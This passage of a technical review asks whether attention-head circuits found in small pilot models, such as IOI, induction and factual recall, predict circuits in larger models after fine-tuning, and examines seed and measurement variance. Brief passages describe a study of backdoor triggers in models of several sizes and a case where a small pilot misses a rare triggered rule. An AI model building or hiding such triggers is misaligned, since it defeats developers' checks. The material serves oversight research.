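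For the IOI algorithm, Tigges and colleagues calculated the shares for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out Pythia-70m because it never learned the task. They used every checkpoint after the circuit had formed in Pythia-160m and about a third of the checkpoints in the larger models. Name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the output. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already occurred, and in Pythia they help by suppressing the repeated name. The shares for the two earlier steps were generally above 50%, and none of the three measures shifted dramatically in any model.

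These results are good evidence that the models share the main steps of an algorithm, but the models could still differ substantially. If the three shares were 70%, 50% and 50% and multiplied along the chain, only about 18% of the effect would pass through heads with the expected role at every step. The test for the earliest step is also fairly lenient, because a head counted as a duplicate token or induction head if its score was above average. The researchers did also inspect its attention patterns by hand.

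The IOI circuit in Pythia-160m, the smallest model, had no duplicate token heads and relied on induction heads to detect the repeated name. The larger models' circuits had both kinds of heads. A forecast based on Pythia-160m would have been right about the algorithm but missed the larger models' duplicate token heads.

Like the name mover that stopped copying names, the main successor head in Pythia-160m (head 9 in layer 5) lost its role during training. This happened near the end, just as head 0 in layer 11 took on the successor role more strongly. Circuit membership was generally more stable in the larger models, so if heads change roles in a small-model pilot, it would be a mistake to forecast as much turnover in the full run.

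### More heads for the same role

Circuits in larger models tended to contain more components. The correlations in the table compare each model's parameter count with the average number of components in its circuits across checkpoints. The evidence for this pattern is probably weaker than the correlations suggest. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than result would meet that threshold. Circuit size also fluctuated considerably during training in some models.

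Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth to larger models having more heads in each role, not to the heads becoming more specialised. A forecast from a small model should therefore give the roles and their shares of the effect, not the number of heads. If there are three name movers in the pilot, there could easily be ten in the full run with the same algorithm.

Parameter count may not be the best measure of model size when carrying a circuit to a larger model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found an induction circuit of 11 heads in Pythia-410M but only three in Pythia-1B. The smaller model has 384 heads and the larger one has 128, so the circuits use similar shares of the heads, 2.9% and 2.3%. In OLMo 1B, a model from another family, three of 256 heads (1.2%) were enough, so the share isn't constant either.

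### Predicting and repairing a larger model

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick used knowledge from a small model to change the behaviour of a larger one. They looked for GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters. Using path patching on 1,000 sentences, they found all the original types of head in the larger model, connected in the same way.

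One role, the negative name mover, worked differently in the two models. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names and lower their scores, including that of the correct answer. The corresponding head in GPT-2 Medium attended only to the repeated name, so it lowered only the wrong answer's score. It was the most important single head for the logit difference. Heads in both models suppress whatever they attend to, but the one in GPT-2 Medium receives different inputs and so helps the model answer correctly. Copy suppression heads help in Pythia too. A forecast should therefore predict the sign of a head's effect separately from its role.

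Merullo and colleagues then studied a different task, Colored Objects. After one solved example, the prompt describes three objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The circuit for this task strongly resembled the IOI circuit. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Duplicate token and induction heads detected that the question repeated the name of an object, and mover heads copied a colour to the output. Between these steps, three "content gatherer" heads passed the mover heads information about which object the question was about. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the relevant words, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Blocking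 three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

In Colored Objects, the S-inhibition heads were active but attended to all three colours, so they did not steer the mover heads toward the right one. The negative mover head mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is inactive. The researchers predicted from the IOI circuit that if these heads attended to the two wrong colours, the mover heads would select the right one.

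Forcing three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the S-inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

The researchers had to know the answer to choose where the heads should attend, so the accuracy gain is not a practical repair. The result for the negative mover is unsurprising, since that head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The effect of the S-inhibition heads is better evidence for the circuit. They have little direct influence on the output, so they had to work mainly through other heads. The mover heads changed as predicted, with their attention to the wrong colours falling by 8.7 percentage points on average and their contribution to the output roughly tripling.

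The study supports using a pilot to forecast roles and how they interact. It doesn't show that a pilot can replace analysis of the larger model, since the researchers had to search GPT-2 Medium for the heads before they could change them. The increase in size was also small, and the two tasks shared far fewer important heads in the GPT-2 models larger than Medium.

### When a role appears and where

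Trott distinguishes five ways circuits in two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, sit at similar positions, develop at similar points in training, have similar connections to other components, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. Role matching relies on function and connections. Trott measured timing and position for 1-back heads, a simple type of head that attends to the previous token.

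He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, nine versions of each trained with different random seeds, and ran them on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, the 1-back score of head $h$ is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the fraction of the head's attention that goes from token $i$ to the token before it. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of the head's attention goes to the preceding token on average.

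At every model size, the highest score in the model began to rise sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves of this score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

The heads' positions varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, scores tended to peak in the middle layers, but the agreement was weak. A forecaster could reasonably predict that a 1-back head will exist and roughly when it will form, but not which head it will be.

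The correlations make the agreement in timing look somewhat stronger than it is. Two curves that start near zero and rise at about the same time will be highly correlated, even if one rises slightly later or peaks lower. Most of the checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, so the study gives little detail about later changes. Trott points out that he measured only attention, which is not enough to show that a head performs a function.

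### Learning which components correspond

Matching roles by hand requires someone to understand the small model's circuit. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to automate the match. They write the importance scores of the small model's heads and MLPs as a row of numbers, $s$, and multiply it by a table of weights, $W$, to predict the scores in the large model:

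$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}}\,W.$$

For example, suppose the small model has two heads with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the large model has three heads. The table

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives predicted scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.54. Two heads in the large model then share the role of the first head in the small one.

To learn $W$, the method uses the predicted scores to set how much of each component's normal activation to keep in the large model, and replaces the rest with the component's activation on a corrupted prompt. It then adjusts $W$ so that the model still gives its normal output while keeping as few components as possible. This requires running the large model on thousands of examples, but not finding its circuit first.

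In the main test, which carried circuits from Llama-3 1B to Llama-3 3B, a $W$ trained on five tasks worked about as well on the sixth as one trained on that task. Other pairs of models gave weaker results, as the table shows for multiple-choice questions. The scores are faithfulness averaged over circuits of all sizes, and they can exceed 1 because a circuit sometimes outperforms the whole model. The last column shows how far the learned $W$ closed the gap between a random $W$ and a direct search in the large model.

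| Small → large model | Random $W$ | Learned $W$ | Direct search | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report recoveries of 28% to 103% for the same results, because they divide the learned score by the direct one without subtracting the score a random $W$ achieves. The success with the 3B model is also less impressive than it looks, because the direct search did much worse on that model than on the 8B model and so was easier to match. The learned scores for the two models are nearly the same. The test set had only 50 questions, and the table uses the best of the available training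 setups for each pair.

They also tried a fixed $W$ that linked each layer in the small model to the two layers at the most similar relative depth in the large one. It scored 0.25 on all six tasks, the same as a random $W$. Relative depth may help narrow the search for the components that play a given role, but it can't identify them by itself.

To use the method in a pilot, a developer could learn $W$ from the two pretrained models, fine-tune only the small one, and use its new scores to predict the large model's circuit after the full run. This would work only if the correspondence still held after fine-tuning, which Shao and colleagues did not test.

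### Choosing a comparable small model

The small model has to be good at the task, or its circuit will be a poor guide to the larger model's. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), four Pythia models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters completed a copying task with at least 92.9% accuracy. Pythia-70M scored between 30% and 67%, and several measurements of its circuits differed from those of the others. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) found that a circuit for syllogisms generalised to sufficiently large models, but activation patterns were erratic in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small was too weak at the Colored Objects task to be useful.

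The two models should also have the same architecture. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 on IOI, induction and factual recall, using six models from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Each Pythia head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine where a head can attend and what it can copy, whereas groups of heads share them in Qwen2.5. The Qwen circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, while the Pythia circuits were spread over tens to hundreds. *Architecture, Not Scale* attributes this difference to the attention mechanism, although the families also differ in other ways, including training data. Whatever the cause, a small Pythia model would be a poor guide to circuit changes in a large Qwen model.

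A circuit may not carry over between models from different families, even if they are similar in size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters with different architectures and found that they used different mechanisms for the same task. The study suggests that each model family will need its own circuit analysis if this persists at larger sizes.

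### From pretrained models to fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from pretrained models on tasks that small models can do, so applying it to fine-tuning is an inference. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, in which case small and large models could differ more.

Circuits may also match less closely across model sizes in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The Pythia models all started from random weights and were trained on the same text, whereas fine-tuning starts with whatever mechanisms each model already has. If the large model can already do the task and the small one can't, fine-tuning may build a new circuit in the small model but strengthen an existing one in the large model. Relying on the pilot would then lead to the wrong prediction that the full run will build a new circuit, even if the two finished circuits contained the same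 roles.

No published study seems to have run the obvious test, which is to fine-tune several sizes of one model family on the same data and compare how their circuits change. The three models in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* come from three different families. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* compared many pretrained models but only one fine-tuned one, a version of GPT-2 Medium whose activation patterns were nearly identical to those of its parent. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared how reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning affect circuits, but only in one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and calls for tests at other sizes.

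*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models of three sizes with backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. Patching activations between prompts with real and fake triggers showed that a small number of heads processed the triggers at every size. These heads were in the upper layers of the 1-billion-parameter model but were spread over more layers in the largest model. This fits the general pattern that functions stay similar across model sizes while their positions become less predictable. But comparing two kinds of prompt can't by itself show how training changed the circuits.

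*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) studied a different question with nearly the right set of models. It fine-tuned eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 10 million short sequences from Pythia's pretraining data. It compared ordinary training with a version that discourages the model from preparing for later words. Ordinary training's advantage in prediction error grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward, but the paper did not compare circuits.

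A small-model pilot can't always use exactly the same training settings as the full run. In that experiment, the smallest models trained on 512 sequences at a time with a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$, while the largest used 64 sequences and a rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$. One pass over the same data therefore took about 20,000 updates in the smallest models and 156,000 in the largest. If two such models ended up with different circuits, the cause could be model size, the number of updates or the size of the updates.

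## Circuits that change with model size

Even when the training settings match, a pilot on a small model can give wrong predictions about the full run because the models differ in size. The small model may be unable to learn the task, or may learn it with a different algorithm. The larger model may use more or fewer attention heads to implement the same algorithm. It may also already have a circuit that the small model has to build during fine-tuning. In the Pythia family, these problems are largely absent for indirect object identification (IOI), but they do occur for other tasks.

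### Tasks that a small model doesn't learn

Larger models often learn tasks that smaller ones fail to learn from the same data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trace this to competition between common and rare examples. They first studied a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks, each made up of several features (independent pieces of information that the answer depends on). A network of width $N$ can store $N$ features. The value of storing feature $j$ of task $k$ is

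$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the task's share of the training examples and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the feature's importance within the task. The best network of width $N$ stores the $N$ features with the highest values.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and its features have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Multiplying each importance by the task's share of the data gives values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature with an importance of 1, so its value is 0.05. Networks of width 1 to 4 store only the common task's features, and a network needs a width of at least 5 to store the rare task's feature. More training doesn't help the narrower networks. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the loss did not improve even when they trained the networks ten times as long.

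This competition produces a cycle of learning and forgetting. A batch with rare examples moves the weights toward the rare task, and the common batches that follow move them back. How strongly they do so depends on how much error remains on the common tasks. In the simplified network, the common tasks' gradient is at most a constant times the square root of that error, so reducing the error a hundredfold lowers the limit tenfold. A wide network has nearly solved the common tasks, so their updates are weak and it retains what it learned from one rare batch until the next.

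Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for a number of steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept its overall frequency constant. Longer gaps reduced learning at every width, but much more steeply in narrow networks. The narrow networks briefly encoded the rare task after each of these batches, then lost it before the next one.

They repeated the test in real language models by pretraining OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text with two artificial tasks mixed in. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Task examples appeared at rates ranging from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and only larger models that saw frequent examples grokked modular addition. A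 small-model pilot can therefore miss a late change even if it runs to the end of training.

The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that improves the comparison task. This similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions, was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. A positive average would by itself help the task, so these figures show that ordinary text disturbs the small model's task neurons more, but not that it erases the task. More direct evidence for forgetting is that the larger models kept more of the improvement when the examples came in bursts.

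Another account of interference suggests that small models may lose less. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports Liu, Liu and Gore's finding that language models represent every token in their vocabulary, but with overlaps that shrink in proportion to the model's width. If the same holds for tasks, a sensitive measurement might detect a noisy version of a rare behaviour in a small model.

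### Rare behaviours in fine-tuning data

Suppose 20 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples teach a model to answer differently when a certain phrase appears. The small model in a pilot run might forget the rule between examples and end with its circuits unchanged, while the full-size model builds a circuit for it. The pilot would then wrongly predict no circuit change for the behaviour that most needed checking. This is an inference from pretraining and may not hold for fine-tuning, which often repeats its data and so gives a small model more chances to learn the rule.

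Huang and colleagues' account applies to tasks that the small model could learn if they were more common. A developer can test this with a second small-model pilot that includes, say, 400 of the special examples. If the model learns the rule, the examples were too rare in the first pilot, and the resulting circuit gives some idea of what might form in the full run. The second pilot can't show whether the full run will learn the rule from 20 examples.

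The spacing of the examples matters too. With 512 sequences per batch, each update would include about one special example. With 64, one would appear about every eight updates. The Pythia fine-tuning experiment on planning ahead used 512 for its smallest model and 64 for its largest. A pilot with these settings would give the small model an advantage and partly hide the effect of size.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that smaller models also forgot more during fine-tuning than larger ones, losing up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, as measured on pretraining data. A pilot run on a small model may therefore do more damage than the full run would to circuits that aren't needed for the new data. Mixing in as little as 1% of pretraining data reduced the forgetting. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*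 (2026), the benefit of mixing in old data was fairly consistent across model sizes.

A small model can also fail because of how it is tested. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Pythia-160M did far worse than random guessing at completing a pair of random tokens that had occurred earlier, and disabling up to 20 attention heads made no meaningful difference. But a Pythia model of the same size did well on the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. It makes sense to try a different prompt before concluding that a model is too small.

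### A different algorithm at a different size

Few-shot learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, is the best-documented case of a mechanism changing with model size. For example, a prompt could give ten English words with their French translations, then an eleventh word to translate. Researchers first attributed this ability to induction heads, mostly from evidence in small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) already described its evidence as weaker for large models.

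*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task, such as "translate into French". To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples, which hides the task, then replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts. They scored each head by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct answer.

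The researchers studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including seven Pythia models. In each, they disabled the attention heads with the highest induction scores or the highest function vector scores and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Heads that scored high for one mechanism also tended to score fairly high for the other, so the researchers repeated the test without disabling the 2% of heads that scored highest for the other mechanism.

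In the 70-million-parameter model, disabling induction heads and disabling function vector heads had similar effects. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two groups widened with model size. A forecaster who ran a pilot on the smallest model would have expected few-shot learning in the full run to depend heavily on induction heads.

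The smallest model already uses both mechanisms, so the change is a shift in the balance between them. It also depends on how researchers measure in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. A forecast that "in-context learning will use induction heads" could therefore be right or wrong about the same model, depending on the measure.

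Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but never the reverse. Small models may not get as far through this change, in which case the small-model pilot would resemble the larger model early in training. This is a guess, and Yin and Steinhardt say their own idea that induction helps models learn the function vector mechanism is also speculation.

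### The same task in more or fewer heads

The share of a model's edges that belong to a circuit can also change with size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the copying circuit contained 29–32% of the edges in Pythia-70M but only 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model's circuit would still have about five to seven times as many edges, because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, and Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads to Pythia-70M's 48. A forecast for the larger model would therefore be far too high if it reused the smaller model's percentage, and too low if it reused the number of edges.

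In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh measured concentration by disabling heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counting how many it took to remove 80% of the model's performance. For factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is", he used both the facts each model could recall and the smaller set that all three models in its family could recall.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts known to the model | Facts known to the whole family |
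|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture predicts concentration better than size does. But the counts for the two families aren't comparable. In Qwen2.5, six or seven heads share one set of keys and values, so a single ablation of that set disables them all. That is more than the two to five heads that had to be disabled in Pythia for IOI, so the IOI results don't show that Qwen2.5's circuit is more concentrated. The difference in factual recall on the shared facts is too large for this sharing of keys and values to explain.

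Within Pythia, the effect of size on factual recall depends on the choice of facts. The circuit appears to become far more concentrated as the model grows when each model's own facts are used, but with the shared facts, the largest model needs more heads than the middle one.

### An abrupt change in Qwen2.5?

Venkatesh also reports a sudden change with model size in where factual recall happens in Qwen2.5. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the most important head was in layer 4, and disabling all the attention heads in layer 0 reduced accuracy by 36%. In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, the most important heads were in layer 0, and disabling all the heads in that layer reduced accuracy by 97% and 93%. The most important heads for IOI also moved, from layer 23 in the smallest model to layer 0 in the other two. A pilot on the smallest model would have identified the wrong layers for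 the larger models on both tasks.

Venkatesh describes this as a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. However, Venkatesh tested no model between those sizes, so a gradual shift would look the same. The paper is also inconsistent about how many ablations the smallest model needs for factual recall, with eight in the text but one in the table.

The layer 0 result may reflect something that nearly every task needs, such as basic processing of the input, rather than a factual recall circuit. In each of the two larger models, the same group of heads in layer 0 was the most important for both IOI and facts, according to the paper's lists of heads. Venkatesh's control ablations were in other layers, so they can't rule this out. A better test would measure how much the same ablation harms the prediction of ordinary text.

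Venkatesh's study has only three models per family and no independent replication. Venkatesh acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of attention type from those of training data, and the two families also received different prompt formats. The results show that a forecaster shouldn't assume the important layers will stay the same within a family, but they are too limited to support a threshold at a particular size or a rule that models with shared keys and values have concentrated circuits.

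A broader comparison also casts doubt on attention type as the explanation. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They corrupted the subject of a sentence, restored individual activations and measured how far the correct answer recovered. They also blocked the output of attention or MLPs in five consecutive layers at the subject's last token.

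In most GPT and LLaMA models, recall depended mainly on early MLPs, while early attention was more important in Qwen. LLaMA and Qwen both share keys and values between heads, so attention type alone can't explain the difference. The number of heads, MLP size, tokenizer and vocabulary size didn't consistently explain it either. The two studies' results differ for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Choe and colleagues found the attention effect concentrated in the fourth layer. Their analysis focused on the subject's last token, which may be part of the reason.

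Recall also differed between sizes in the same family. Blocking early MLPs damaged recall most in LLaMA-3.1-8B, while blocking early attention damaged it most in LLaMA-3.2-3B. However, restoring activations in the 3B model showed no clear role for attention at that position, so part of the difference may come from the method. Most of the Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters relied on early attention. This is compatible with Venkatesh's shift, because a five-layer block starting at layer 0 includes layer 4.

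The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further, and they generally recalled facts in the same places as their base models. The full-size pretrained model may therefore be a better guide than a smaller fine-tuned model to where the model will recall facts after the full run.

### Building a circuit in one model and reusing it in another

If fine-tuning builds a circuit in the small model that the large pretrained model already has, the pilot will lead to the false prediction that the full run will build it too. In a hypothetical case, a 1-billion-parameter model answers 5% of two-step arithmetic questions correctly before fine-tuning, and a 30-billion-parameter model answers 70%. After fine-tuning, both reach 95% with the same algorithm.

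No published study seems to have shown directly that model size affects how fine-tuning changes circuits, but it would fit existing results. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning reused the existing circuit in a model that already tracked entities fairly well. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* found larger changes, especially in the circuit's edges, in models that start out poor at the task, and argues that Prakash and colleagues' conclusion may not apply to them. If starting ability makes the difference, model size will matter too, because larger models can do more before fine-tuning.

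The order in which models learn skills could help identify the tasks at risk. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Neubig, 2026) tracked simple tasks during the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order in which models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks was similar across 45 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.81. Models usually learned tasks that combine several skills after the skills themselves. The risk is therefore probably greatest for tasks just beyond what the small model can do. The small model may already have the component skills, in which case fine-tuning would mostly have to connect them.

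A developer can detect this problem before training by testing both pretrained models on the task. If their accuracies are far apart, the developer could give the small model an easier version, such as one-step arithmetic, on which it is about as accurate as the large model is on the real task. Because this changes the task, it works better for predicting whether fine-tuning will reuse existing circuits than for predicting which components will be involved.

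### A ladder of sizes

Testing whether a trend continues with model size takes at least three sizes, fine-tuned with the same recipe, because a line fits any two points. The forecaster predicts the largest model's circuit from the smaller models' circuits and then checks the prediction. Increasing the size by a constant factor, such as from 0.5 to 1.5 to 4.5 billion parameters, spaces the models evenly on a log scale.

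Venkatesh's Pythia results show how such a check can fail. On the shared facts, the number of heads falls from 135 to 50 between the two smaller models. Extending that trend on a logarithmic scale predicts about 24 heads for Pythia-6.9B, but it has 93. With each model's own facts, the same calculation predicts 14, but the actual number is 4. A forecaster with only the two smaller models would have had no reason to distrust either trend.

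An apparent jump between model sizes may come from the measurement. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports on research finding that abilities that seem to appear suddenly can develop gradually when measured differently. If an answer has five tokens and three models get each token right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their accuracy on whole answers is about 3%, 17% and 59%. Whole-answer accuracy seems to jump, although per-token accuracy rises steadily. Logit differences and the share of the effect that passes through each role are better measures for comparing model sizes than whether each model has the circuit.

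The models should also come from one family and differ as little as possible except in size. Even the way a model reached its size can affect its circuits. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with models that gained layers during training or ran the same layers repeatedly. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for few-shot learning.

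A ladder can't rule out a break above its largest model. In the example with a common and a rare task, the rare task leaves no trace in networks of width 1, 2 and 4, yet a network of width 5 learns it. Testing more widths below 5 would make the pattern look more convincing without improving the forecast. In practice, the untested range can be wide, such as tenfold when the ladder ends at 7 billion parameters and the full run has 70 billion.

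The forecaster can narrow this gap by adding the full-size pretrained model, to check whether the starting circuits follow the trend. It may also help to measure how long each model in the ladder retains a rare behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, small networks briefly learned the rare task after each batch, and wider ones kept more of it until the next batch. If retention rises with model size, the full run may learn the behaviour even though none of the smaller models did. Huang and colleagues did not test whether retention can predict the size at which this happens.

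## Random seeds and measurement error

A pilot run and the full run can appear to end with different circuits even if they match in model size and training length. Random choices, such as the order of the data, may have led the runs to learn different circuits (seed variance). Or both runs may have learned the same circuit, but the search returned a different version of it for each model (measurement error). Training more pilots helps estimate seed variance. To address measurement error, researchers need to use more example sentences and repeat the search on the same model.

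### One model, several circuits

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a problem of statistical estimation. What researchers want to know is an edge's average effect over all the inputs that belong to the task,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\left[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\right],$$

where $S$ is the effect of patching edge $e$ on the input $x$ with activations from its corrupted version. A search can only average over a finite sample, so its scores contain sampling error. Picking the top edges then magnifies the error, because a tiny change in the scores can swap an edge just above the cut-off with one just below it.

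An edge's measured effect varies a lot between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues patched the edges of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent inputs leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to tell an important edge from a useless one, but not to rank two edges whose effects differ by 5%.

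To see what this does to circuits, they repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples. They drew each sample from the original dataset with replacement, so it contained some examples several times and omitted others. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same kind. The table gives averages over up to three tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole model give different answers.

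| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard similarity between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Bootstrap samples changed the circuits most, which is surprising because new sentences should disturb the scores at least as much as repeated ones. The rows are not fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. Tuning made little difference to stability, so the pretrained Llama model and its tuned version probably need about the same number of examples.

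Some of the instability may come from very small circuits. In a comparison of search settings on the tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and each failed to match the whole model on at least 69% of inputs. If two seven-edge circuits share five edges, their Jaccard similarity is only 5/9, or 0.56. Larger circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour could well be more stable.

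The search settings can matter even more than the data. On the greater-than task, summing each edge's scores over all inputs gave a circuit with a similarity of 0.57 to the most typical circuit in the comparison, while taking the median score gave one with a similarity of only 0.09. A forecaster who changes such a setting between the pilot and the full run could mistake the resulting difference for a change in the circuit.

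Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean similarity over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits that come close to this standard, with similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 between searches with different examples, but it compared only three searches.

### Resampling, rephrasing and single sentences

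*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when the search uses new examples from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the same task is worded differently. Sample-wise variance is how much a fixed circuit's faithfulness varies from one sentence to the next.

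To reduce resampling variance, they propose a new scoring method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted input to the clean one in $K$ steps and computes a gradient $g_k$ at each. If $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

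EAP-IG weights all gradients equally, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps and by 0.1 in the second, with gradients of 2 and 10. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average gradient, which gives a score of $1 \times 6 = 6$, while CEAP gives $1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8$. The large gradient counts for less in CEAP because the activation rises by only 0.1 in that step.

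Wu and colleagues compared the methods on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. They took four separate sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 per task, searched for a circuit with each set, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits were about as similar to one another as EAP-IG's, and often more similar, with comparable faithfulness and compute use. Switching to CEAP therefore has little downside for a forecaster, but the forecaster still has to measure the remaining variation.

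Averaging over more data doesn't remove rephrasing variance, which reflects real differences in how the model handles different sentences. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them. A circuit averaged over both groups therefore depends on how many sentences come from each template. Forecasters should use the same mix of templates for the pilot and the full run, and preferably score each template separately.

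Wu and colleagues say that sample-wise variance is mostly harmless. They score a circuit by $U = |1 - F|$, where $F$, its faithfulness on one sentence, is the circuit's change in output between the corrupted and clean inputs divided by the model's change. If the model's output changes by 1.0 and the circuit's by 1.1, $U$ is 0.1. If the changes are 0.02 and 0.12, the circuit is off by the same amount, but $U$ is 5. A few sentences on which the model's output barely changes can therefore give a good circuit a very bad score. Dividing the circuit's average change by the model's average change would avoid most of this problem.

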